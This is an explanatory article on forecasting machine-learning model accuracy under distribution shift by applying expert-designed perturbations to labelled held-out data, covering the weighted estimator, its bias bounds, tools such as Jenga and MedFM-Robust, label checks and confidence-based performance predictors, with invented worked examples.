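# Expert-Designed Perturbations of Held-Out Data as Forecasts of Performance Under Distribution Shift

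## Estimating performance on data that have not been labelled yet

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on examples of the same kind as those it learned from. In use, the model meets data that differ, such as patients of another hospital, weather of another season, or pictures from a camera with a dirty lens. Researchers call such a difference a *distribution shift*. The direct way to measure how much accuracy the model loses is to collect cases from the new setting together with their correct answers, or *labels*, but these often come late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of fraud, which a company may confirm only after an investigation, and loan default, which shows up months after the decision to lend.

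Expert-designed perturbation can estimate a model's performance before deployment because it needs no data from the new setting. People who know where the model will be used write down the changes they expect, a developer applies those changes to labelled test examples, and the model's score on the altered examples serves as the estimate. Most current methods start later. For example, the method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) works on an unlabelled batch of the new data, as does a *performance predictor*, a second model that estimates the first model's accuracy on such a batch.

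### Source, target and the kinds of shift

The *source distribution* is the population of cases from which the developers drew the training and test data. The *target distribution* is the population of cases the model will meet in use. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter whose source is the mail of a group of current users and whose target is the mail of one new user. *Held-out source data* are labelled examples from the source distribution that the developers kept out of training, such as a thousand of the current users' messages. The model's *clean accuracy* is its accuracy on the unaltered held-out examples.

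A *natural shift* is a difference between source and target data that arose in the world and is present in the data as collected. For *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to predict precipitation from weather data for tropical, dry and mild temperate climates between September and early April. Their ensemble of ten models was right 68.2% of the time on held-out data from the same climates and months, and 46.7% on data from snowy and polar climates between May and July. A *synthetic shift* is one that somebody produces by perturbing existing data, for example by adding random noise to photographs. Both terms follow *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which reserves "natural" for test sets of unmodified images.

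*Concept shift* is a change in how labels relate to inputs, rather than in how often different inputs occur. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Part of such a drop may come from a change in inputs, if Maryland has more of the kinds of people that the model already got wrong in West Virginia. But if people with the same recorded characteristics are more likely to have a job in one state than in the other, that is concept shift, which cannot be detected from the inputs alone.

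### The estimator

The model is $f$, an input is $x$ and its label is $y$. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the average loss is one minus the accuracy. There are $n$ held-out examples.

The experts name $K$ conditions that they expect in use. For each condition $k$ the developer writes a *perturbation* $T_k$, a specified change to the input; one of them can be "leave the input alone". Each condition also gets a weight $w_k$, the share of cases in use that the experts expect to fall under it, and the weights add up to 1. The developer then applies every $T_k$ to every held-out input, keeps the original label, runs the model and averages:

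$$\hat R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(T_k(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Reliability engineers call the list of weights the *operational profile*. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) defines it as a vector of probabilities over separate classes of demand, which a team either estimates from a usage log or declares. The weights can matter as much as the perturbations. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. (The weighted average is 73% for an even mix and 87% for a mix of nine to one in favour of the first set.) Changing only the assumed mix substantially changed the inferred reliability, and the mixes were illustrative, not measured.

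Reweighting existing examples cannot show how a model will perform under conditions that are absent from the data, but altering the inputs can add those conditions. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), who use reweighting in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, note that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department. A perturbation can add fog to a dataset that has none, but somebody has to be right about how fog changes the picture.

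### When the estimate is exact

The *perturbed distribution*, $\tilde P$, is the distribution of cases produced by drawing a source case at random, picking condition $k$ with probability $w_k$, applying $T_k$ to the input and keeping the label. Averaged over possible test sets, $\hat R$ equals the expected loss under $\tilde P$. This average is also the expected loss in use if the target distribution, $Q$, is the same as $\tilde P$. For that to hold, the perturbations must be *label-preserving*, meaning that the original label is still correct after each one.

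Keeping the old labels can be a mistake. Leest and colleagues show this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded listening might fall because a database operation failed and replaced some users' activity counts with zeros. Those users listen as much as ever, so the old labels still hold. Recorded listening might also fall because people really do listen less, in which case more of them are about to leave and the old labels are wrong. The recorded inputs can look alike in both cases.

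The team simulated both and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, with a method that matches new cases to earlier ones and carries the labels across. Under the database fault, its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.09 from assuming no change. Under the change in behaviour, its error was 0.41, compared with 0.12 from assuming no change. Reweighting the labelled cases to match the new inputs had the opposite pattern, with an error of 0.01 under the change in behaviour and 0.16 under the fault. This example covers only one dataset and one classifier, but the large error matters because a perturbation test also assumes that labels carry over from the original cases to the changed ones.

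A perturbation can also make a label wrong by being too strong. Its *severity* is the setting that controls how strong it is or what share of examples it affects. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) drew zigzag lines over handwritten digits. One line joined the two upper strokes of a 4, and the model read it as a 9. A person might have misread it too. Their estimate assumes that the chances of the various labels for a given input stay the same after the change. They prove that if these chances differ by at most ε for every input, the estimated loss is off by at most 2ε. (Their losses can run from −1 to 1. For losses between 0 and 1, the argument below gives ε.) Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as they point out, earlier work has shown that performance cannot be estimated without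 target labels if the shift can be anything.

### How far off it can be

When $Q$ and $\tilde P$ differ, the estimator has a *bias*, an error that remains even with unlimited test data. For a loss between 0 and 1 the bias has a simple ceiling:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}[\ell]\,\big| \;\le\; d_{TV}(\tilde P, Q)$$

The right-hand side is the *total variation distance*. Each distribution assigns a probability to every yes-or-no statement about a labelled case, such as "the picture is mostly grey and the label is *cyclist*". The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any such statement. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cases in common.

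*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) gives a short proof that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the average losses under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions. Subtracting ½ from the loss shifts both averages equally, so their difference doesn't change, and the shifted loss is always between −½ and ½. The difference between the averages is therefore at most half the sum, over all cases, of the absolute differences between the two distributions. That sum is twice the total variation distance, which gives the bound.

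This ceiling probably can't be computed in practice. Ben-David and colleagues, who prove a related bound on a classifier's error in a new domain, point out that the distance can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They also find it too strict, because it counts every difference between the distributions, including those that have nothing to do with the model's mistakes. For example, simulated fog could differ from real fog only in a faint pixel pattern that the model ignores, and the distance would be large even though the bias was zero. The bound is useful mostly for showing that any error left after testing on enough images comes from the mismatch between the perturbed distribution and the target.

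### An example with fog and blur

The following numbers are invented. A model classifies frames from a roadside camera. Its accuracy is 0.92 on normal held-out frames, 0.74 on the same frames with simulated fog and 0.66 with simulated blur. The operators expect 60% normal frames, 30% fog and 10% blur. The forecast is

$$0.6 \times 0.92 + 0.3 \times 0.74 + 0.1 \times 0.66 = 0.84.$$

Suppose the simulated fog is easier than real fog, and accuracy in real fog is only 0.64. If the rest of the forecast is right, the true overall accuracy is 0.552 + 0.192 + 0.066 = 0.81. The forecast is then 3 points too high, which is the 10-point error on fog multiplied by fog's share of the frames.

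Suppose the developer has 1,000 images and gives each one condition, drawn at random with the weights above. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the result, is $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16 / 1000}$, or about 0.012. The usual 95% interval runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.86, which excludes the true value. With 100,000 images the standard error falls to about 0.001, so the estimate of 0.84 becomes very precise. More images will not bring it closer to the true value, because they all carry the same simulated fog.

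The previous section's upper bound on the bias is loose here. Even if a detector could always tell simulated fog from real fog, the total variation distance would be only 0.3, because the other 70% of the frames match. The bound therefore allows a bias of up to 0.3, but the actual bias is 0.03.

Wrong weights cause similar errors. If the fog simulation were perfect but half of all frames were foggy, with the extra foggy frames replacing normal ones, the true accuracy would be 0.80.

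### Which model, which condition, what accuracy

A buyer comparing systems wants such a test to show which model will do best, an engineer deciding what to fix wants to know which condition will reduce performance most, and whoever approves the deployment wants to know what the accuracy will be. The same test can predict one of these well and another poorly.

To choose a model, it is enough to rank the candidates correctly. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2025) ranks models by how consistent their predictions stay under small perturbations. The best model can depend on whether the criterion is the drop in accuracy or the accuracy after the shift. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 under a shift with one whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. They call the first more robust because it loses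 less, but the second is the better choice for a buyer who cares about accuracy after the shift.

The camera example gets the worst condition wrong. In simulation, blur hurts most, at 0.66 against 0.74 for fog. In reality fog is worse, at 0.64. An engineer with one week to spend might work on blur because of this, although the headline forecast was only 3 points off. (Fog also costs more in total, even on the simulated numbers, because it is three times as common. The engineer has to decide whether "hurts most" means per frame or overall.)

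Studies of these questions repeatedly use three measures. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely predicted and observed values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Rank correlation* compares only the order of the values. *Forecast error* is the average absolute gap between predicted and observed performance. Suppose a test predicts accuracies of 0.92, 0.74 and 0.66 for three conditions, and the observed values are 0.82, 0.64 and 0.56. Both correlations are 1, but every prediction is 10 percentage points too high. The engineer can still use these predictions, but the person approving the deployment can't unless somebody knows the offset in advance.

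Experts choose the perturbations to reflect changes they expect in use, and the developer uses the perturbed data only to measure the model's performance. An adversarial attack instead searches for any small change that makes a particular model fail, while training augmentation adds altered examples to the training data to improve the model.

Researchers disagree about how useful the measurement is. Some treat the weighted score as a forecast of performance in use, which can be checked later against labels from the deployment. Taori and colleagues doubt that synthetic shifts reveal much about real ones, because they found that robustness to synthetic shifts often didn't carry over to real shifts in a study of 204 image classifiers. Others, instead of forecasting, ask whether a model meets stated requirements or how badly it could do. Subbaswamy and colleagues, for example, let the user specify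 what may change and then look for the part of the data on which the model does worst.

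## How experts turn knowledge of a deployment into perturbations

To supply the perturbations $T_k$ and the weights $w_k$ in the estimator $\hat R$, a team has to decide what could change in use, how to reproduce each change in the data, which examples it affects and how severely, and which changes occur together. Someone then has to check that the original labels still hold. In *JENGA*, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2021) describe an open-source Python library of the same name that handles several of these decisions for tabular data. They wrote it after years of maintaining machine-learning applications and based its perturbations on faults they had met there.

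### Listing what can change

One of those faults involved a linear model whose inputs included a person's age. A software engineer who didn't know the model in detail wrote code that replaced missing ages with zero, the default for a whole number in many programming languages, so the model treated people with no recorded age as toddlers.

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so setting age to zero removes age's contribution. In an invented example, each year of age adds 0.05 to the log-odds of a high income (the logarithm of the probability of a high income divided by the probability of a low one). Changing a 40-year-old's age to zero lowers the log-odds by 2, which would reduce a predicted probability of 50% to 12%. The person's income hasn't changed, so the original label is still correct, and a developer can reproduce the fault on labelled test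 data.

Schelter and colleagues argue that production errors frequently begin in code rather than in the world. In one case they describe, the code that prepared the training data and the code that prepared the live data ran in different cloud environments and slowly diverged. They also encountered data stores that garbled non-Western text, and durations that were miscalculated because holiday dates vary by year and country. Some business teams had given the model's developers an unrepresentative sample. Perturbing the inputs can't imitate that problem, because it lies in which cases were included rather than in how their data was processed.

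The causes of distribution shift in medical images are mostly physical. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 40 perturbation types for eight kinds of imaging. Twelve of them, such as blur, noise, rotation and JPEG compression, apply to any image. The other 28 imitate faults of particular machines or procedures, such as metal streaks in CT, ghost images in MRI, acoustic shadows in ultrasound, bubbles and glare in endoscopy, and uneven staining of tissue slides. Each dataset gets only the perturbations that make sense for it.

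The team applied the perturbations to two models that outline organs and lesions, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, both from 2023. Of the 15 most damaging perturbations, 9 were specific to medicine, so a team with only a generic list would have missed most of the worst cases. This doesn't quite show that a typical medical perturbation does more harm than a general one, since medical perturbations also make up most of the catalogue. For the version of MedSAM with all its parameters retrained, the medical perturbations did more harm on average than the general ones on three of the five datasets, and less on the brain tumour and endoscopy datasets.

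The same team also tested five models that answer questions about images or describe them: LLaVA-Med, two versions of MedGemma, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). Gemini was the most accurate at answering questions about clean images, at 67.0%, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 points under perturbation, while the other models each lost fewer than 8 points.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models give the same medical advice however a patient writes. They named six groups of patients, including people with health anxiety, people with limited English and people with little technical skill, and used these groups to design nine ways of rewriting a patient's message.

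### Turning a cause into an operation

In Jenga, a perturbation is a function that takes a table and returns an altered copy. Schelter and colleagues show how to write one that simulates a developer accidentally recording durations in milliseconds when the model expects seconds. The code copies the test table, picks a share of the rows and multiplies the duration in those rows by 1,000. A 90-second phone call becomes 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours.

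The library has other operations, each modelled on an error that occurs in practice. One swaps values between two columns, as when people mix up the fields of a form. Another replaces letters with accented ones, as when a program reads a web page in the wrong encoding. The toddler fault takes two operations, first blanking the age and then writing a zero. Leaving out the zero would test a different fault, because a model may handle an explicit blank well.

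Text is harder to perturb, since changing words tends to change their meaning. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that labels medical papers by type and study design, for example as a case report or a randomized trial. A randomized trial can concern eyes or feet, so changing the topic should not change the label. The team used the UMLS Metathesaurus, a thesaurus of medical concepts, to find terms for drugs, diseases, body parts, genes, places and physiology. They replaced these terms with synonyms or with different concepts of the same type. In one example, they replaced colorectal cancer with a stage IV tumour of the bladder.

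In the harshest test, they replaced every such term with a different concept and then deleted, inserted or swapped words at random. The classifier, which builds on SPECTER2 (an encoder for scientific text from around 2023), fell from an F1 score of 0.668 to 0.573 and no longer assigned about a quarter of the labels it had previously got right. So the model was relying partly on topic, such as which diseases were studied in the trials it was trained on.

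For patient messages, Gourabathina and colleagues used fixed rules for five of the nine rewrites, such as putting everything in capitals or adding stray letters. For the other four they asked a language model, Llama-3-8B, to swap or remove the patient's gender or to change the tone. The instruction for an uncertain tone asked for hedges like "kind of" and "maybe", and a patient who had developed a rash now only thought so. (Linguists have written explicit rules for imitating dialects, and image-editing models can alter photographs on request.)

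The team tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all from 2023 or 2024. Because language models can give different answers to the same question, the team also measured how often the advice changed when they sent the original message again, and used that rate as a baseline. On average, the rewrites changed the advice on whether to manage the problem at home about 7 percentage points more often than this baseline. Rewrites in a colourful tone, with exclamations and intensifiers, changed it 13 points more often than the baseline.

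With cameras, a developer can sometimes run the real process instead of imitating its result. A camera's software turns the sensor's raw readings into a finished picture, so cameras with different software produce different pictures of the same scene. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022) presents a way to start from the raw readings and emulate that processing under other settings. The labels still apply because the scene is the same. The framework doesn't yet model changes to the lens, aperture or sensor, which alter the raw readings. It also needs those readings, while most applications use finished pictures.

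### Choosing which examples to change

A Jenga user names a column, the share of rows to change and one of three rules for picking the rows. Schelter and colleagues took the rules from the statistics of missing data. With marital status as the column, they might work like this:

- *Completely at random.* A faulty connection loses one value in twenty, whoever it belongs to.
- *Depending on other columns.* The mobile version of a form has no field for marital status, and younger people use it more.
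- *Depending on the value itself.* Divorced people leave the field blank more often than married people do.

The team tried all three on a logistic regression that predicts from demographic data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They blanked 1%, 10%, 50% or 99% of the values in one of four columns, and repeated each setting ten times. They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner.

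Missing marital status did the most harm, followed by missing education. Missing occupation did little harm until about half the values were gone, and missing work class (whether someone works for a private firm or the government, for example) did hardly any. An engineer may know from experience which columns tend to go missing, but still needs the test to measure how much harm each loss does.

The rule for picking rows also mattered. The model performed somewhat better when the gaps in marital status depended on the value itself than under the other two rules. Schelter and colleagues don't explain why. The gaps may have fallen mostly on the most common value, in which case filling them with that value would usually restore the right answer. The researchers tried that repair, a placeholder symbol, and a separate neural network that predicts the missing value from the rest of the row, and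 none was best in every case.

It is hard to guess which faults will matter, so the team also had Jenga generate 250 random perturbations for a different model, which predicts whether readers found a product review helpful. They tested whether a set of automatic data checks would catch the harmful ones, defined as those that lowered performance by more than 3%. The checks caught 88 harmful perturbations, missed 48, and raised false alarms over 39 harmless ones. The remaining 75 raised no alarm and were harmless, often because they changed columns that the model does not use. One of the missed perturbations multiplied the star ratings, for which the checks had no valid range set. A team could also use random perturbations to extend its list of causes, by asking of each harmful one whether anything in the deployment could produce it.

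### Setting the severity

The cause sometimes determines how strong a perturbation should be. Milliseconds are always a factor of 1,000 and a zero is always a zero, so the only open question is how many rows the fault affects. That share behaves more like a weight than like a strength. If the fault hits rows completely at random and the measure is accuracy, then on average

$$a(r) = (1-r)\,a_0 + r\,a_1,$$

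where $a_0$ is the clean accuracy, $a_1$ is the accuracy when the fault affects every row, and $r$ is the share of affected rows. A team needs to run only the extreme case and can put in the share later. With invented accuracies of 0.85 and 0.75, and logs that show 4% of values missing, the forecast is 0.846. (AUC doesn't follow a straight line, because it compares pairs of people and the fault may hit one of them, both or neither.)

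Fog, blur, sensor noise and anxious writing vary in strength, and accuracy can fall slowly at first and then quickly as they get stronger. A developer therefore has to test several strengths and know which ones occur in the deployment. Photographs of a plain grey card taken with the target camera show how much noise it adds, and a hospital's past scans show how bad its motion blur usually is. Even unlabelled data from the new site would help, since the developer could check whether the perturbed images match the real ones in noise, brightness and sharpness.

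Published studies mostly use conventions instead:

| Study | How the team set severity |
|---|---|
| Schelter and colleagues | Missing values in 1%, 10%, 50% or 99% of rows; noise with a standard deviation drawn from between 2 and 5 |
| Cui and colleagues | Five bands of similarity between the original image and the altered one |
| Ming and colleagues | 30%, 50% or 100% of topical terms replaced; main test at 100% with random word edits on top |
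| Gourabathina and colleagues | Stray letters at 3% of positions and extra spaces at 1.5%, tuned to look realistic but noticeable |

The similarity bands in *MedFM-Robust* are the most systematic of these. They use the *structural similarity index*, or SSIM, which compares two images and equals 1 if they are identical. SSIM between the original and perturbed images is 0.90 to 0.98 at the mildest level and 0.50 to 0.59 at the most severe. For each perturbation, a program searches for a setting that produces an SSIM in the target band, though some perturbations never reach the most severe band.

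This makes it fair to say that a model performs better on blur than on glare at the same level of visible change, but its score at level 3 isn't a forecast for any hospital. A clinic with a good scanner might see level 1 motion blur every day and never see level 5, while its endoscopes might produce level 4 glare in half of their images. Cui and colleagues set the levels from the images alone, so a hospital would have to find out which levels occur in its own images.

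### Combinations and weights

Real changes often occur together. In the camera example from the previous section, each frame had only one condition, with fog in 30% of frames and blur in 10%. If frames could have both, and the two were independent, 3% would have both. If the blur comes from moisture that settles on the lens in foggy weather, as many as 10% could have both. A team can treat "fog with blur" as a separate condition with its own weight, and should apply the operations in the order they happen in the world. Jenga and *MedFM-Robust* test one perturbation at a time by default, which leaves open how well separate tests predict the effect of a combination.

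Researchers in this area pay the least attention to how perturbations are weighted. Schelter and colleagues report each perturbation separately and leave the user to judge how likely it is. Cui and colleagues average the loss over all perturbation types at a given level, weighting each type equally. As a forecast, that average would apply to a hospital where every image has exactly one artefact and all types of artefact are equally common. Cui and colleagues use the average to compare models, and equal weights are reasonable for that if nobody knows the real ones. But a different mix of artefacts could change which model performs best.

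Some weights are easy to measure. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about what a patient should do next. Its accuracy was 91.7% on the original texts and fell by 10.1 points when the patient's tone was made more colourful. The loss in use is about 1 point if one patient in ten writes like that and about 5 points if half of them do. A clinic could estimate the share by reading a few hundred of its own messages, without medical labels.

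### Checking that the labels survive

With software faults, a developer can usually work out by reasoning whether the correct label still holds. For example, losing a record of someone's age doesn't change what they earn. Ming and colleagues reason similarly when they restrict their substitutions to topical terms. This is fairly convincing for the substitutions alone, but less so for the random edits. Their own example ends up as a sentence about a "Malignant neoplasm of dome urinary IV". Human readers could still work out the study design from the rest of the abstract, but they might not be able to if a random deletion removed the word "randomized".

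Reasoning also has limits in medicine. Before swapping a patient's gender, *Sense and Sensitivity* excluded every case that contained a word from a long list that included "pregnancy", "prostate" and "testosterone". A word list catches conditions that only one sex can have, but it won't catch all those that are merely more common in one sex, where the swap could change what a good doctor would advise.

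The alternative is to ask experts about the altered text without showing them the original. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), three medical students from a group of 36 read each of 800 texts and answered three questions about treatment. No student saw two versions of the same case. Someone who had seen both might notice what had changed and give the same answer to be consistent.

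One kind of rewrite in that study did change the experts' answers. GPT-4 turned case descriptions into doctor-patient conversations, then summarized the conversations. Experts who read these versions recommended more self-care and fewer tests than those who read the originals. The team suspects that such rewriting can hide or play down clinical details. If it does, the original label may be wrong for the new text, and a model that changes its answer may be right to do so.

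The readers also often disagreed with each other. The team measured agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 0 when readers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. Disagreement makes label checks less reliable than they seem. Suppose each reader gives the better-supported answer 80% of the time. A majority of three then gives it 90% of the time, and two separate panels reading the same unaltered text would reach different verdicts on about 19% of cases. A team that sees 19% of verdicts change after a rewrite may therefore be seeing only random disagreement between panels. To find out, it needs a second panel to read the originals, just as Gourabathina and colleagues asked the language models twice.

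For *Sense and Sensitivity*, ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience replaced the students. The correct answer for a case was the majority of three physicians on the original text, and again nobody saw two versions of one case. The team then repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority stayed the same after the rewrite. This table gives the average change in accuracy on those cases:

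| Respondent | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

All five models date from 2024 or 2025. The physicians' answers were steady partly because the team kept only cases on which their majority hadn't changed. That selection can't explain the models' losses, which are the more informative result. The losses on these cases make it much harder to blame the drop on bad labels, at least for Qwen and DeepSeek. The team notes that an unchanged yes or no doesn't prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. A rewrite could make a problem sound more urgent while the answer to "should this patient see a doctor?" remains yes.

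Expert time is expensive, so some researchers train a second model to check whether images are valid. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPNAQQAL*, trained classifiers on images that people had judged valid or invalid. The images came from five programs that alter or generate pictures to find ones that a classifier gets wrong. Two crowdworkers judged each image, and the researchers discarded any image on which the two disagreed. On the rest, DeepNaqqal matched the human verdict for 98.0% of handwritten digits, 85.9% of house numbers and 96.1% of photographs. GPT-5.1, given only a written definition of validity, matched it for 78.2%, 75.2% and 92.2%.

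Those figures are for fairly clear cases, because the borderline images had been removed. The altered images had also fooled particular classifiers, all designed in 2014 or earlier, and images with fog or motion blur chosen by an expert may look quite different. A more basic problem is that the researchers call an image valid if it belongs to the task and an expert could give it some label from the list. A handwritten 5 that a perturbation has turned into a clear 6 passes that test, although its old label is now wrong. To check labels with such a classifier, a developer would have to train it to predict whether people still see a 5.

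## Forecasting accuracy from errors that experts specify

An engineer who has watched a data pipeline fail can usually predict that some ages will go missing again, but rarely whether this will affect 2% of rows or 40%. The estimator $\hat R$ needs that number as a weight. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that does not require it. An expert names the errors she expects, and a performance predictor estimates the deployed model's accuracy on each new unlabelled batch from the model's outputs. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, who later wrote Jenga, developed the method further in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020).

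This method is the best argument for treating specified perturbations as forecasts, because it produces a number that anyone can check when the labels arrive. It needs a batch of data from the deployment, so the number comes later than the one from $\hat R$, and too late for a buyer who has to choose a model months ahead. An operator can still use it to decide whether to act on today's predictions when the labels won't arrive until next quarter.

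### From perturbed copies to an alarm

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The expert declares the types of error she expects, such as missing values or swapped columns.
2. A program applies those errors to labelled test data, producing many perturbed copies.
3. The program runs the deployed model on every copy.
4. For each copy, it records the model's accuracy and the percentiles of the model's outputs.
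5. It fits a regression that predicts the accuracy from the percentiles.
6. When an unlabelled batch arrives, the program computes the same percentiles for it, and the regression converts them into a predicted accuracy. If the prediction is below a threshold chosen by the operator, the program raises an alarm.

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its *confidence* in an answer is the probability of the class it picks. The 10th percentile of confidence is the value that a tenth of the answers fall below. A list of percentiles can therefore distinguish a batch where confidence is fairly high on every answer from one where it is close to 1 on about half the answers and close to chance on the rest.

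Each copy $j$ has percentiles $q_j$ and accuracy $a_j$. The developer fits a function $h$ so that $h(q_j)$ is close to $a_j$, then uses $h(q^*)$ to forecast the accuracy of a new batch with percentiles $q^*$. This works only if batches with the same percentiles have roughly the same accuracy.

The program needs only the model's outputs, so a company can use it on a model that it rents from a cloud provider and can't inspect. It also avoids some false alarms. In *Towards Automated Data Quality Management for Machine Learning*, Rukat, Lange and colleagues describe a model that ignores one of its input columns. When that column changes, a check on the input data may raise an alarm, but the model's outputs and the forecast stay the same. They also mention the drawback that the program's alarm doesn't show which rows or columns caused the drop in performance.

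BBVA, a Spanish bank, has published an implementation of the method. Its documentation says the method works well under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Concept shift, a change in those probabilities, can lower the accuracy without moving the percentiles.

The method's supporters also claim that it can work for errors missing from the expert's list. Rukat and colleagues say their experiments indicate that a standard set of common error types is often enough to train the regression, so the expert may not be needed. A plausible reason is that many faults affect the outputs in similar ways. A model usually becomes less confident when a person's age is missing, and it may become less confident in much the same way when two columns are swapped. The regression then only has to learn what accuracy to expect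 for a given loss of confidence.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company uses a logistic regression to predict which customers will cancel their contracts. The inputs include the customer's age and the length of their last phone call. The expert declares one error, missing ages, and the program makes two perturbed copies of the test data:

| Test data | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
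|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 20% of ages missing | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 50% of ages missing | 0.775 | 0.68 |

To keep things simple, the regression uses only the mean confidence $c$, not the percentiles. Each 0.05 of lost confidence goes with 0.08 of lost accuracy, so the three points lie on a line:

$$\hat a = 0.88 + 1.6\,(c - 0.90)$$

A new unlabeled batch has a mean confidence of 0.82, so its predicted accuracy is 0.88 − 1.6 × 0.08 = 0.752. If the operator wants an alarm when predicted accuracy is below 0.80, the program raises one.

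The line is exact because the fault affects rows at random. Accuracy therefore falls in proportion to the share $r$ of affected rows, as in the previous section's formula for $a(r)$, and so does mean confidence. Here $a = 0.88 - 0.40r$ and $c = 0.90 - 0.25r$. The regression in effect uses the mean confidence of 0.82 to estimate $r$, the weight that the expert couldn't supply, as 0.32, which again gives an accuracy of 0.752.

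The company could not have used the confidence itself as the forecast, because at 0.82 it would have been 7 points too high. Guillory (2021) notes in *Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions* that average confidence often overestimates accuracy. In the example, the overestimate grows from 2 points on unaltered data to 9.5 points when half of the ages are missing. The regression can correct for it only because the perturbed copies have labels.

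### An error that nobody declared

Now suppose the company installs a new phone system that handles 70% of customers and records call lengths in milliseconds instead of seconds. A 90-second call becomes 25 hours, as in the Jenga example, and call length outweighs every other feature in the regression. The model predicts with nearly 1.00 confidence that all these customers will cancel, but only 48% do.

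For the other 30% of customers nothing has changed, so the mean confidence and the true accuracy are

$$0.7 \times 1.00 + 0.3 \times 0.90 = 0.97, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.48 + 0.3 \times 0.88 = 0.60.$$

The regression converts a mean confidence of 0.97 into a predicted accuracy of 0.99, which is 39 percentage points too high. This triggers no alarm because the batch appears to be better than the unaltered test data.

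If the expert had declared wrong units as a possible error, the regression could have learned how this error affects the confidence scores. It would need more than the mean, because high confidence goes with high accuracy when ages are missing and with low accuracy when units are wrong. Percentiles can separate the two faults, because even the 40th percentile of confidence is about 1.00 in the batch with wrong units, which is unlikely on any copy with missing ages. But they help only if the training copies include the fault.

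A cautious developer could also refuse to forecast when a batch lies outside the range of the training copies, whose mean confidence was never above 0.90. Changing the type of regression isn't enough. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can't predict an accuracy higher than any it was fitted on, so it would give at most 0.88 here. A forecast of 0.88 would still be 28 points too high and wouldn't set off the alarm.

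*Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker) does something similar for single examples. It flags inputs that lie too far from the expected data distribution, so that the accuracy estimate doesn't rely on the model's outputs for them. On 13 image classification tasks with natural and synthetic shifts, this reduced forecast error by a median of 27% compared with the best existing method. Although the method was tested on images, such a check ought to catch an input like a 25-hour phone call.

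A forecast can also come with an interval. In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2020) trained a further model to estimate a performance predictor's likely error on a given batch. They trained it on many simulated shifts in other datasets, where they knew the true accuracy. The most informative inputs came from classifiers trained to distinguish the test rows from the new rows. With the faulty phone data, such a classifier would succeed almost every time, which should widen the interval. But the team simulated shifts only by changing which rows appear in the data, so the model was never trained on values in the wrong unit.

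None of these repairs can make the method work for every shift, because any accuracy estimate made without target labels rests on assumptions about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that making such an estimate is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the target, and they add that the assumptions may go unstated. Expert lists have an advantage here because they state their assumptions. An engineer who reads "our data may have missing ages and swapped columns" can object that it leaves out the new phone system.

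### Tests on tabular data

Redyuk and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression and a neural network, using three datasets and four kinds of shift: missing values, numeric outliers, swapped values and an adversarial attack. The forecast error was 0.01, or one percentage point, in most cases. The forecasts also distinguished slight drops in performance from catastrophic ones.

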